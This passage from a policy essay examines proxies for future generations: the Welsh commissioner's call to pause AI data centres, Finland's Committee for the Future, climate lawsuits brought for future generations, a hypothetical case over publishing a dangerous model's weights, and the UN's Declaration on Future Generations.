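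In November he went further and called for a pause in approving new AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards. He also wanted decisions about them to follow the Act (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). The countryside charity CPRW backed the call and wants approvals to stop until somebody has assessed the centres' combined effect on the environment (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

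That collective effect is a good reason for someone like the commissioner to get involved. A council's planning committee considers one application at a time, and no committee is responsible for the total. Each data centre may look acceptable even if ten of them would exhaust the spare capacity of a grid or a reservoir. A temporary pause with a stated condition for ending it also suits a trustee who wants to keep options open, since a finished data centre is likely to stay for decades. But Wales could lose investment to places that continue to approve applications, and if the guidance took years to write, the pause would be close to a ban.

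The Welsh Government does not appear to have replied publicly by early December. The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had already rejected the idea for the UK as a whole in September, when he told an MP that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" and argued that data centres could attract investment, according to James (2026), in *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*. But the Welsh Government is responsible for planning in Wales, so its ministers could still decide differently.

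Welsh ministers had just held up a data centre planned for the site of a hospital park-and-ride in Cardiff. In early September they issued a direction that prevented the council from approving it while they considered whether to intervene (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). In November they took over the application less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). Both steps came before Walker's call for a pause, so his call can't have prompted them. They show that ministers already have a power to delay data centres, which the commissioner can only ask them to use.

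### What this reaches

A pause would affect where companies build data centres in Wales and how much land, power and water these use, but it would have almost no effect on how companies develop frontier models. A developer that could not get computing capacity near Cardiff would probably find it in another country, and even a large data centre in Wales might run models trained elsewhere. The commissioner has no right to see a company's safety tests, and companies do not have to explain to him why they train particular values into a model or publish its weights.

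The Act applies more widely to how public services use AI. A health board that buys a diagnostic system, or a council that uses AI to help assess families in need, already has to apply the five ways of working to its plans. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, this duty may matter more in the long run than a pause on new buildings. But it would depend on the same public bodies whose plans, according to the Auditor General, have sometimes barely considered the Act.

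## Finland: a standing committee of members of parliament

Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and the Welsh commissioner wants the Senedd to set up one of its own. The committee's 17 members are all sitting members of parliament (MPs). Unlike the office-holders in Israel, Hungary and Wales, they can vote on laws, but the committee seldom handles bills and cannot delay them.

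The parties share the seats according to their strength in parliament. The Committee for the Future's minutes, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 7/2026 vp* (2026), show that members of eight parties attended a meeting in February 2026. The chair, Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance, and the deputy chair, Timo Harakka of the Social Democrats, both belonged to the opposition.

### Two MPs and a motion

The committee owes its existence mainly to two MPs from Helsinki University of Technology. Martti Tiuri, a conservative, thought that MPs were too busy to keep up with science. Eero Paloheimo, a Green, had entered parliament to fight short-term thinking. He collected signatures from a record 167 of the 200 MPs for a motion that would have amended the constitution to require every government to report on long-term challenges.

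*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2023) describes fierce opposition to the committee from parliament's leading officials and politicians, who argued that existing committees could look ahead for themselves and that a body covering every subject might interfere with their work. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had helped push Finland into a deep recession, which made long-term planning more attractive. Parliament accepted the motion after reducing the proposed constitutional duty to a resolution.

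The committee was temporary at first. In December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against making it permanent, but the full parliament overruled that decision by 96 votes to 73.

Tiuri and Paloheimo had planned for this resistance. They based the committee's work on a government report because such reports never led to a confidence vote and no other committee handled them. This made the committee easier to accept but gave it little direct influence on legislation.

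### The report and the reply

The government sends parliament a Report on the Future once in each four-year term. Past themes include ageing, a carbon-neutral Finland and the future of work. The committee hears dozens of experts, most of them academics, and writes parliament's reply, which can raise subjects the government left out.

The reply includes resolutions, and once the full parliament approves them, the government reports every year on what it has done about them. They remain in force after an election until the committee drops them. In Wales, by contrast, the commissioner had to ask a new government to answer old recommendations again. Of the six powers, the Finnish committee therefore has the power to speak and a mild form of the power to demand reasons.

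But these resolutions are often vague. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) interviewed 14 current and former members, chairs and officials for *Encouraging a longer time horizon* and found that many resolutions spread responsibility across several ministries, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has carried them out.

The resolutions seem to work best when they concern how the government looks ahead. The Committee for the Future's latest reply, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), notes that all the ministries prepared the government's new report together, as parliament had asked in earlier resolutions.

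Timing has been another weakness. The committee usually finishes its reply near the end of a term, when parliament is busy with other matters. In 2026 it proposed that officials publish their broad analysis before each election, so that parties could use it in their campaigns and coalition talks. The new government would then choose a narrower theme and set out its measures early in the term. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo supported the idea in the debate recorded in the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), saying that such a paper would have been very valuable when he was negotiating his own coalition.

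### Looking decades ahead

According to Rose, Paula Tiihonen, the committee's longtime secretary, said it looks 20 to 50 years ahead. Nobody can forecast politics or technology over that period, so the committee works with scenarios.

For the government's latest report, officials identified 14 major uncertainties, such as China, the global economy and technology, and sketched four ways each might develop by 2045. They combined these into four global scenarios: co-operation, dominance by technology giants, rival blocs and a crumbling international order. They also added "wild cards", such as an ice age in Europe or the end of the World Wide Web.

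The aim is to find policies that would help in several of these worlds. Kontula gave parliament the example of climate change, where Finland must prepare for fairly rapid warming but also for cooling, in case ocean currents slow down. This approach suits a trustee who wants to keep options open, because it doesn't require guessing what people in 2045 will want.

Experts who gave evidence to the committee praised the report's quality but complained that it did not estimate how likely each scenario was, which made it hard to set priorities. The committee agreed and asked for more systematic estimates. Any probabilities for the world order in 2045 would be very rough, but without them a minister can put off dealing with a near-certain danger as easily as an unlikely one.

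The committee also chooses its own subjects, and since 1996 it has assessed new technologies for parliament. It produced 76 publications between 2000 and 2018, on topics from nanotechnology to local democracy, with a research budget of only about €70,000 a year. Outside experts do much of the work. The Finnish MP Tynkkynen acknowledged the shortage of money in the title of *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism* (2014). Many of Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees said the reports rarely attract much attention in parliament, because few MPs have time to read them.

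### Why it leaves bills alone

Finland's other committees spend most of their time on government bills, and parliament cannot pass a bill until a committee has reported on it. The Committee for the Future does not report on bills. It can send its views to the committee in charge of a bill, but between 2000 and 2018 it issued only 82 statements, of which one dealt with legislation and the rest with budgets, government reports and similar documents. Some members considered even these a waste of time.

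This restraint is deliberate. Party discipline is strong in the Eduskunta, and a government needs its MPs to support its bills, but it has much less reason to control a discussion of what Finland may look like in 2045. Members can therefore change their minds, work with opponents and spend six months deciding what to study. Koskimaa and Raunio compare the committee to an academic seminar.

The drawback is that members deliberate together far from where decisions are made. The ordinary committees' main work is scrutinising bills, and the Finnish chapter in Siefken and Rommetvedt's *Parliamentary Committees in the Policy Process* (2022) argues that the Eduskunta's committees have more influence than researchers had thought. The philosopher Simon Caney has proposed that a committee like Finland's should examine every policy initiative that comes before parliament. That would give the committee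 a say while parliament is deciding, but it would also bring in the party discipline that the Finnish committee has avoided. With only four clerks, the Finnish committee also could not examine many bills closely.

### Its work on AI

In April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the Committee for the Future invited two characters created with GPT-3, Muskie and Saara, to a meeting about the United Nations' development goals. The committee's *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022) reproduces the conversations in full and discusses the technology's threats and opportunities. Also in 2021, the committee consulted experts on using AI in foresight, as its *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) records.

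By 2025 the committee was using AI in its own research. *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (2025) used AI to help anticipate the robots' effects on society, and tested how well the method worked. Another AI-assisted study, *Societal transformations 2026–2045*, covers 100 radical technologies. Readers can load its data into ChatGPT or another model and ask questions about it, though the quality of the answers depends on the model.

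In February 2026 the committee held a hearing on the threats and opportunities of AI. The Committee for the Future's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026) lists as witnesses a specialist from Finland's cyber security centre, an analyst from a European centre for countering hybrid threats, and a researcher from the University of Helsinki, but no AI company. The agency responsible for Finland's emergency supplies sent written evidence.

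Kontula presented the results to parliament on 27 May. She said that AI could bring major opportunities but could also increase inequality, unsettle the labour market and make hostile influence easier, and that preparing was urgent. The committee's resolutions called for stronger preparation. These are sensible concerns for a country that mostly uses frontier models developed elsewhere, but she did not mention in her summary the decisions that later generations would find hardest to reverse, such as publishing a powerful model's weights.

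There is no clear sign that any of this work has changed a law or a budget. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes, but they spoke in 2019, before most of the AI work. Orpo did not mention AI when he replied to Kontula in the May debate.

The subject may reach legislation through another committee. The Employment and Equality Committee's *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (2026), a response to the same government report, concentrates on AI and working life, and that committee does handle bills. The Committee for the Future can also hold a hearing on AI at any time. But its strongest instrument, a resolution in its reply to the government, normally comes once every four years, and AI companies replace their models far more often.

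### What members take with them

The committee may have more effect on its own members than on the rest of parliament. The members Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed valued the chance to learn about large subjects without party quarrels, but did not see the committee as a place to gain power. An MP who learns about an environmental danger there can later raise it in the Finance Committee.

Some members later held offices where they could use what they learned. By 2020, four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on the committee. One of them, Jyrki Katainen, who also chaired it, said that his time there "left a powerful mark on me" and affected his later priorities. This is encouraging, but ambitious politicians sit on several committees during a career, and it is hard to identify a decision that Katainen would have made differently had he served on another one instead.

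Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025) provide firmer evidence in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, which measures how much MPs talked about the future in parliament before, during and after serving on the committee. Because the study compares the same MPs over time, its result does not simply reflect the committee's appeal to those who already cared about the long run. Membership added about one future-focused sentence in every 300, or one in every ten five-minute speeches if each speech contains 30 sentences.

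The effect is statistically significant but modest. It concerns what members say, which may differ from how they vote, and leaves out anything they do in ministries or private meetings. In *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) draw on 18 interviews to conclude that the committee's direct effects on policy have been "selective at best". They are more confident that it strengthened the wider network through which ministries, researchers and campaigners study the future.

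### Why it has lasted

No body in Rose's survey has lasted longer than the Committee for the Future. One explanation is that MPs feel it belongs to them. They created it against the advice of senior officials, many want to serve on it, and it brings the Eduskunta prestige. Harakka told parliament that when he travels, people show more interest in his committee post than in any of his other titles. In Sweden, where governments ran such work themselves, an interviewee told Koskimaa and Raunio that new governments usually stopped their predecessors' projects.

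A less flattering explanation for the committee's survival is that nobody has a reason to abolish it. Parliament could abolish it by changing its standing orders, but the committee takes no power from ministers, parties or other committees, and few politicians would want to say publicly that the future is unimportant. Koskimaa and Raunio write that it can be seen as a "harmless sideshow", which helps it last. They contrast it with the Israeli and Hungarian offices, which they consider too strong for the political support those offices had. Germany's parliament has twice rejected a full committee for the future because existing committees feared a rival.

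Harmlessness can't fully explain the committee's survival, though. Argentina's Senate set up a purely consultative Future Commission in 2019, and it closed within months, after a change of government. The four proxies with the weakest formal powers in Rose's survey also no longer exist. A weak body makes few enemies, but it still needs supporters, and the Finnish committee seems to have had them among MPs.

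The committee may also have survived partly because it is in Finland. The country's National Commission on Sustainable Development, a stakeholder council set up in the same year, had also survived when Rose made his survey. Finland's political culture, in which parties co-operate across the government-opposition divide, probably helped both bodies.

The committee may soon find out how much of its support depends on making few demands of others. It has argued since 2024 for a law on responsibility between generations, and in May 2026 Harakka said all the parties on the committee were preparing a joint bill. The committee also proposed a resolution asking the government to promote such a law, to restore young people's faith in the future, help people start families and strengthen the basic rights of future generations. Orpo called the idea at least worth investigating, but warned it would need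 resources. A law requiring ministries to assess long-term effects would create work for people who can now ignore the committee, and some of them might begin to resent it.

### Politicians as proxies

The best argument for using sitting politicians is democratic legitimacy. Voters elected the committee's members and can remove them, so the objection that unelected guardians would overrule elected politicians does not apply. Koskimaa and Raunio add that including the opposition brings in views that a government's own planners might leave out. It also gives a future governing party some stake in the work before it takes office.

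But members are accountable to present voters, and future people cannot vote, so members have little reason to side with future people when the two groups' interests conflict. Rose's definition requires giving future people at least equal weight, but no committee rule appears to hold individual members to that standard. A member who tried to meet it could lose a seat by supporting an expensive policy whose benefits arrive in 2070.

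The electoral risk may be smaller than politicians fear. Lindholm and colleagues found that how future-oriented candidates were had no significant effect on the votes they won. However, voters can accept a candidate's general interest in the future much more easily than a specific tax rise.

Members could still be surrogate representatives in Mansbridge's sense, since they may share a commitment to people who cannot elect them. Members of the German parliament's advisory council on sustainable development see themselves as representing future generations, according to research that Rose cites. The Finnish committee describes a more modest mission on the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page, which is to generate dialogue with the government about major problems and opportunities. Harakka defines future generations as both today's children and Finns not yet born, and the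 proposed law's first stated aim concerns young people already alive.

The committee therefore seems to help the representatives of present voters consider future people, rather than representing future people itself. This is useful when MPs neglect the future because they lack time or information, but much less so when they understand a long-term harm and their voters benefit from what causes it. Stronger powers alone would not solve that problem, because the same politicians would decide whether to use them.

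## Courts: claims brought for future generations

Judges, unlike advisers or parliamentary committees, can order a government to do something it has refused to do. Hungary's ombudsman used the courts in this way, and a Senedd committee has suggested that the Welsh commissioner might do the same. People who hold no public office have also sued over the long-term effects of government policy, relying on two arguments.

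Some plaintiffs ask to sue as representatives of people not yet born. If the court agrees, they have what Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey call intergenerational standing. Others, often children, sue for themselves and argue that a decision made now will harm them later in life. Only a representative can complain about harm that will begin after everyone now alive has died, but when a child sues for herself, the judge does not have to decide whether unborn people have rights and who may speak for them.

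### Suing for the unborn in the Philippines

In 1990 a group of Philippine children and an environmental network, represented by the lawyer Antonio Oposa, asked a court to order the Department of Environment and Natural Resources to cancel the country's timber licences and issue no more. The constitution requires the state to protect the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". The children said they were suing for unborn generations as well as their own.

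The trial court dismissed the case, finding that the children had not shown a violation of any legal right, that logging was a political question, and that cancelling licences would break contracts. In July 1993 the Supreme Court rejected all three grounds in *Oposa v Factoran*. It had "no difficulty" in ruling that the children could sue for succeeding generations. The judges reasoned that each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next, and that by asserting their own right the children were also carrying out that responsibility. They added that a timber licence is a permit the government can revoke, not a contract.

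The ruling became famous abroad, but it did not cancel any licences. The Supreme Court let the children sue on behalf of future generations, sent the case back for trial, and allowed them to add the licence holders as defendants. According to the blog post *The End of Oposa* (2007), their lawyers did not pursue the case, and it never went to trial.

University College Cork's entry on *Oposa v. Factoran* in a database of children's cases credits the lawsuit with contributing to forest protection, and mentions a ban on logging in old-growth forests and a fall in the number of licence holders. But the ban dates from 1991, two years before the ruling. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure for it, though people were already debating a ban on all logging when Oposa first proposed the case.

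Fulgencio Factoran, the defendant and the environment secretary at the time, wrote in *A Reaction to the Right to a Balanced and Healthful Ecology* (1994) that he had welcomed the lawsuit. He told his lawyers to drop all technical objections and go to trial quickly. He wanted officials to put on record why they had allowed logging, so that later generations could read the reasons. His lawyers worried about setting a bad precedent for the government and fought the case on procedure instead.

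Factoran still thought that the Supreme Court was wrong to treat logging as a matter for judges. He pointed out that loggers and manufacturers can go to court too. One judge had blocked a government ban on a pesticide already proven toxic. Another issued restraining orders that let an illegal logger remove timber the department had confiscated. As a former minister, Factoran may have been inclined to prefer ministerial discretion, but his examples give reason to doubt that courts will favour the long term.

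### Whether the unborn plaintiffs made a difference

The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan-Magno has argued for years that foreign admirers misread *Oposa*. His *Artificial Judicial Environmental Activism* (2007) describes the case as an aberration in the record of a court that often ruled against environmental protection. *The End of Oposa* argues, more technically, that the remarks about future generations were not binding on later courts, because the children had their own right to a healthy environment and could have sued without mentioning anyone else. *The end of cute* (2015), on the same blog, adds that litigators have never relied on the ruling about standing, because they need only invoke their own rights.

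Whether or not the remarks were binding, the Supreme Court later turned them into a rule. Since 2010 its procedure for environmental cases has let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of "generations yet unborn". One of its judges soon had second thoughts. Leonen (2015), in a *Concurring Opinion*, called such lawsuits dangerous for three reasons:

- They may shut out the arguments of people who cannot take part.
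- The interests at stake may conflict so much that the court ends up deciding a political issue.
- They may oversimplify a complex question, since nobody can determine what future generations' true interests are.

Leonen's most troubling concern is about people who cannot take part in the case. A judgment normally binds everyone whom the parties represent. If a citizen sues for future generations and argues the case badly, people born decades later could find that a court has already decided their claim. Leonen would have preferred to abandon *Oposa* altogether. Failing that, he would allow such a lawsuit only if it sought to prevent an imminent catastrophe, relied on an existing legal right, and represented nobody, born or unborn, who could have a conflicting interest. Hardly any claim could meet the last condition, because even keeping the climate habitable imposes burdens that some future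 people might have preferred to avoid.

The case before Leonen shows that including future generations as plaintiffs may add little. Two groups challenged oil exploration in the Tañon Strait, a protected stretch of sea. Leonen rejected the standing of the first group, who claimed to speak for the strait's whales and dolphins. The second group fished there and sued for themselves, their families and future generations. He accepted their standing because their catch had already fallen, and he agreed with the court that the exploration contract was illegal. The fishers would presumably have won without suing for future generations.

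Standing for future generations would matter more when no living person has been harmed or soon will be, but courts have the least evidence of harm in those cases.

### Germany's carbon budget

In Germany, young people won a climate case without representing anyone else. Several groups of complainants, many of them children, challenged the Climate Change Act of 2019, which required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) states that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect them, but nobody can bring a constitutional complaint in their name. The complainants succeeded because the Act threatened their own freedom after 2030. The court reached that conclusion in six steps:

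1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, which includes acting on climate change. Parliament had written the Paris target into the Act, limiting warming to well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, so the court treated that target as the constitutional standard.
2. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, and nobody yet knows how to remove it on a large scale. A temperature limit therefore implies a finite budget of emissions.
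3. A government advisory council had calculated Germany's budget as 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards. This figure gave a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C and allotted Germany a share of the world's budget equal to its 1.1 per cent share of the world's population.
4. The Act allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which a little over 6 billion would be carbon dioxide. That left less than 1 billion tonnes, which would barely last another year.
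5. As the budget runs out, the duty to act on climate change weighs more heavily against other rights. Later governments would have to restrict travel, manufacturing and much of daily life more severely. By allowing so much before 2030, the Act already limited what the complainants would be free to do afterwards. Since nobody could reverse the emissions, they did not have to wait for the restrictions before suing.
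6. Parliament may impose such burdens only if it spreads them fairly over time. The Act required the government to set limits for the years after 2030 just once, in 2025, which gave people too little notice to develop alternatives.

The court gave Parliament until the end of 2022 to correct the last fault. It said in its press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), that one generation must not use up much of the carbon budget while doing little to cut emissions if this would leave the next with drastic cuts and severe losses of freedom.

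The world's remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C was estimated at 420 billion tonnes from 2018, but uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could change that by 400 billion tonnes in either direction. Because of this uncertainty, the court did not treat 6.7 billion tonnes as a legal maximum or find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional. But it held that Parliament must take account of reliable signs of possible serious or irreversible harm even when the science is unsettled, and it considered the 6.7 billion tonne figure good enough to show a risk that Parliament had to plan for.

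Parliament acted well before the deadline. Germanwatch, an environmental group, reports that the Bundestag passed the reformed Act in June 2021, three months after the order. The Act raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040, and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court had demanded only a plan for the years after 2030, so politicians went further than they had to. The election due that September and the European Union's move to raise its own targets probably helped, but the speed of the change strongly suggests that the ruling mattered too. In 2024 a later government relaxed the Act's yearly limits for individual sectors such as transport but kept the overall targets.

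The ruling protects future people indirectly. The complainants could sue because they would live under the restrictions after 2030, much as Campos would protect later generations by protecting living children. The court denied standing to two environmental associations that wanted to act as "advocates of nature". It also held that complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not rely on the argument about future freedom, since German restrictions would not apply to them. Nobody alive today could bring this kind of claim over a harm that begins in 2150.

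### Losing on standing, or winning with little effect

Courts elsewhere have been divided. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report that many constitutions now mention future generations, but judges usually leave it to legislatures to apply these clauses. But in 1997 Chile's Supreme Court struck down the approval of a $350 million logging project, interpreting the right to an unpolluted environment as protecting future generations too. In 2015 a Dutch court also ruled against its government, in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, and ordered it to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2020. The higher Dutch courts upheld the order.

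*Juliana v United States* shows how a strong claim can fail. In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government for supporting fossil fuels despite knowing the danger. The climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for future generations. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that some of the young people had suffered real injuries and that government policy had plausibly contributed to them. But it held, by two votes to one, that they lacked standing because no judge could provide the plan they asked for, which would have phased out fossil fuel emissions across the whole economy. The plaintiffs tried again with a narrower claim, but the appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, and it never reached trial.

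In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), four elderly women and an association with more than 2,000 members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court rejected the women's individual claims because they did not meet its test for individuals, which requires unusually intense exposure to harm and a pressing need for protection. It accepted the association's claim and found that Switzerland had violated its members' rights, partly because the country had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit on emissions.

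This is almost the reverse of the German rule, which admitted individuals and excluded associations. Allowing associations to sue helps with long-run claims because an association can outlive its members. The judges worried that short-term interests would prevail over those of later generations, but they based the state's legal obligations on the rights of people now alive. Two months later, both chambers of the Swiss parliament resisted the ruling, declaring that the country was already doing enough.

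In *Held v Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as mines and power plants. They relied on the state constitution, which promises a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". A judge struck down the law in 2023, and Montana's Supreme Court upheld that decision in December 2024. The legislature rewrote the law in 2025. Officials must now assess the emissions of some fossil fuel projects, but the legislature treated these reviews as information, not as grounds for refusing a permit. The state can therefore comply with much of the ruling by calculating a project's emissions and then approving it.

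In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice concluded that states should have due regard for the interests of future generations and the long-term effects of their conduct when they carry out their climate obligations. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting those obligations, not as a source of a separate right that future people or their representatives could enforce.

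The opinion isn't binding, but it could strengthen a later case. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey mention a proposal for a Pacific island state to sue a major emitter on behalf of the state's future generations. The judges have since said that states owe their main climate obligations to the international community as a whole, so a state may be able to bring a claim over a breach even if it has not suffered special harm. It would still need a basis for the court's jurisdiction over the emitter.

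### What an AI claim would need

Suppose a 15-year-old sues because her government allowed a company to publish the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. She would need a defendant who owes her a legal duty, evidence connecting the decision to a harm, a standard for judging whether the defendant breached that duty, and a court order that would help.

The government is the easier defendant, because constitutional and human rights mainly bind states. The German court held that the state's duty to protect life covers environmental dangers whoever causes them, and a lawyer could argue that it covers dangers from AI too. But judges intervene only if a government has done nothing, or if its precautions are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of what protection requires. The complainants in the climate case lost on this point. The court cited, among other precedents,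 its 1978 decision on a fast-breeder nuclear reactor, which upheld the law permitting the reactor and left Parliament to judge the remaining risk. A government that enforces the EU's AI Act could probably show that it has taken precautions. The claim would be stronger against a government with no frontier AI law.

A claimant could sue the AI company that made the decision, but she would need to show that it owed her a duty. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court cancelled the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but could not determine what percentage the law required. An AI developer might likewise owe the public a general duty of care that is too vague for a judge to turn into a specific order.

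Causation is harder to prove for AI than for climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it, so a court can add up a country's emissions and estimate their contribution. The harm from a published model depends on what it can do, who uses it, how well others defend themselves, and whether a rival would soon have published something similar. Companies also hold much of the evidence. The German judges could rely on published estimates that scientists had checked, but a judge in an AI case might want evidence like the material that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

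Any order would have to come early because nobody can recall published weights. The young claimant would have to learn of the company's plan in time to get an injunction before publication, which would give the judge a power to delay. The Philippine children spent three years winning permission to go to trial, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. A judge can grant an injunction within days but would have to decide on thin evidence. Factoran's department lost its confiscated logs because of a decision made that way.

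Only the German court's reasoning about irreversibility would help the claimant. The court allowed people to sue before any harm had occurred because nobody could correct the course of events once it had begun. That reasoning applies well to published model weights, which can't be recalled, but poorly to an ordinary release, which the developer can withdraw.

### Why AI has no carbon budget

The German complainants won because they could show that emissions now would leave less room for emissions later. Frontier AI has no comparable stock that one generation uses up at the expense of the next. A training run that crosses a computing threshold in the EU or California does not reduce the amount of computing that anyone may use in 2040. There is also no known relationship between total computing and total harm. Two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they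 can do and how safely they behave.

A limit on how capable models may become, such as the one Altman and Brockman proposed, would give judges something to measure. But it would be a threshold rather than a budget, so a company that stayed just below it would not use up anyone else's share. A company that crossed it would break the rule whether or not future people lost any freedom.

The German argument also depended on law as much as on physics. Parliament had committed itself to a temperature limit, and the constitution would oblige later governments to impose harsher restrictions as that limit approached. The judges could therefore hold Parliament to its own target and show that allowing emissions now would lead to restrictions later. No AI law described so far contains a long-run target of that kind, so a judge would have to invent one, which would invite the objection that courts are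 deciding policy.

A lawyer could still argue more loosely that if a government lets companies publish dangerous models now, a later government might have to monitor laboratories, computers and private messages much more closely to prevent attacks. That would limit the freedom of people who are now young. This is a reasonable political argument, and a trustee for future people should worry about this risk, among others. It is a weak legal claim, because the later government might choose better defences instead of surveillance, and nobody can calculate how much freedom would be lost.

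The claimant might do better to seek a court order requiring the government to assess irreversible effects before it permits or funds a particular use of AI, and to publish its reasons. Judges are more comfortable with procedural orders like this because they do not have to choose the policy. But Montana's young plaintiffs won something similar, and their state can still approve the projects they objected to. Such an order would also cover only government decisions. In most countries a company needs no permit to publish a model's weights, so there may be no official decision for a court to review.

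A legislature could change that by adopting a standard that a court can apply. It might prohibit companies from publishing a model's weights until an independent evaluator has confirmed that the model lacks certain abilities, and allow a public guardian or a qualified association to sue a company that publishes them anyway. The judge would only have to decide whether the evaluation took place and what the evaluator found. The plaintiff would not have to prove what people in 2100 will want or claim to represent them.

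## The United Nations and the European Union: declarations, envoys and a commissioner

Most of the bodies described so far can act only within one country, but people almost anywhere can use a model that a company releases in California. Campaigners and a few governments have wanted an international office for future people since 1992, but the United Nations (UN) still has none. The European Union has a commissioner with "intergenerational fairness" in his title, though most of his work concerns people already alive.

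### From guardian to envoy

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Malta formally proposed "a guardian for future generations". *Ombudspersons for Future Generations* (Pearce, 2012) reports that the idea did not reach the summit's final declaration. Malta later created a guardian of its own.

Campaigners tried again at Rio+20, the follow-up conference in 2012. They wanted a High Commissioner for Future Generations. The UN already used the title "High Commissioner" for its heads of human rights and refugee work. In Pearce's version, the commissioner would lead a UN-wide strategy, examine how proposed projects might affect future people, and warn of gaps in policy. The office might eventually hear complaints about UN policy from campaign groups, but nothing in her plan would have let it overrule a government.

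Negotiators weakened the proposal and then removed it. According to the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity, the first draft committed states only "to further consider" creating the office. A later draft contained a lesser post, a High-Level Representative for Sustainable Development and Future Generations, but the campaigner Vincent (2012) reported that Brazil, the host, had deleted it. *Rio+20*, by Smith and Parnell, notes that the final document mentions future generations several times.

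States asked the UN Secretary-General for a report, *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013). According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, its options included a High Commissioner and a special envoy. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an envoy in *Our Common Agenda*, his programme for reforming the UN.

The Mary Robinson Foundation's *Global Guardians* (2018) counted more than 200 General Assembly resolutions that recognised the needs of future generations, but found no mechanism for representing them in UN decisions.

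### What states promised in 2024

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and its two annexes, the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI. According to *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, states contested every sentence of the Declaration for months.

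The Declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which excludes today's young people. States promised to take future generations' interests into account in present decisions. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) calls it the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognise those interests. But the Declaration is not a treaty, so states are not legally bound to follow it.

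The sixth principle of the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* calls for "responsible and ethical use" of new technology, guided by equity and solidarity, and for closing digital divides within and between countries. A poor country that wants better access to AI could cite this principle, and so could a country that wants a company to keep a dangerous model's weights private. The principle gives little guidance on choosing between these aims.

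Two parts of the Declaration are more concrete. States will meet in 2028 to review what they have done to implement it, using a report from the Secretary-General. They also "took note" of Guterres's proposal for an envoy, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

### An envoy on hold

A few weeks after the summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, said that Guterres intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". Tilbury found the post still empty in August 2026, and there is no sign of an appointment since. The UN's *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks the proposal, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's reforms and finances.

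The UN has already written the envoy's terms of reference. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an appeal by the foresight organisation SOIF, lists the main tasks as helping states apply the Declaration, connecting it to negotiations on other global issues, and getting UN agencies to act on it. The power to speak is the only one of the six that the envoy would clearly have.

In June 2025 the member states' budget committee refused to fund the post, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out. The United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* calls this a mistake. It argues that an envoy could help states decide which UN work to keep, using long-term tests like those in Wales. It also claims that the UN has "already agreed" on the role, which is an overstatement because states only took note of it.

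The post would probably have been cheap. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Urge Swift Funding Approval to Launch Special Envoy Mandate* reports a request for $871,200 in 2025 to support another envoy, on Islamophobia. The UN's regular budget that year was about $3.7 billion. But the UN was seeking cuts of 20 per cent, largely because the United States had withdrawn funding, so it was a bad time to propose a new post.

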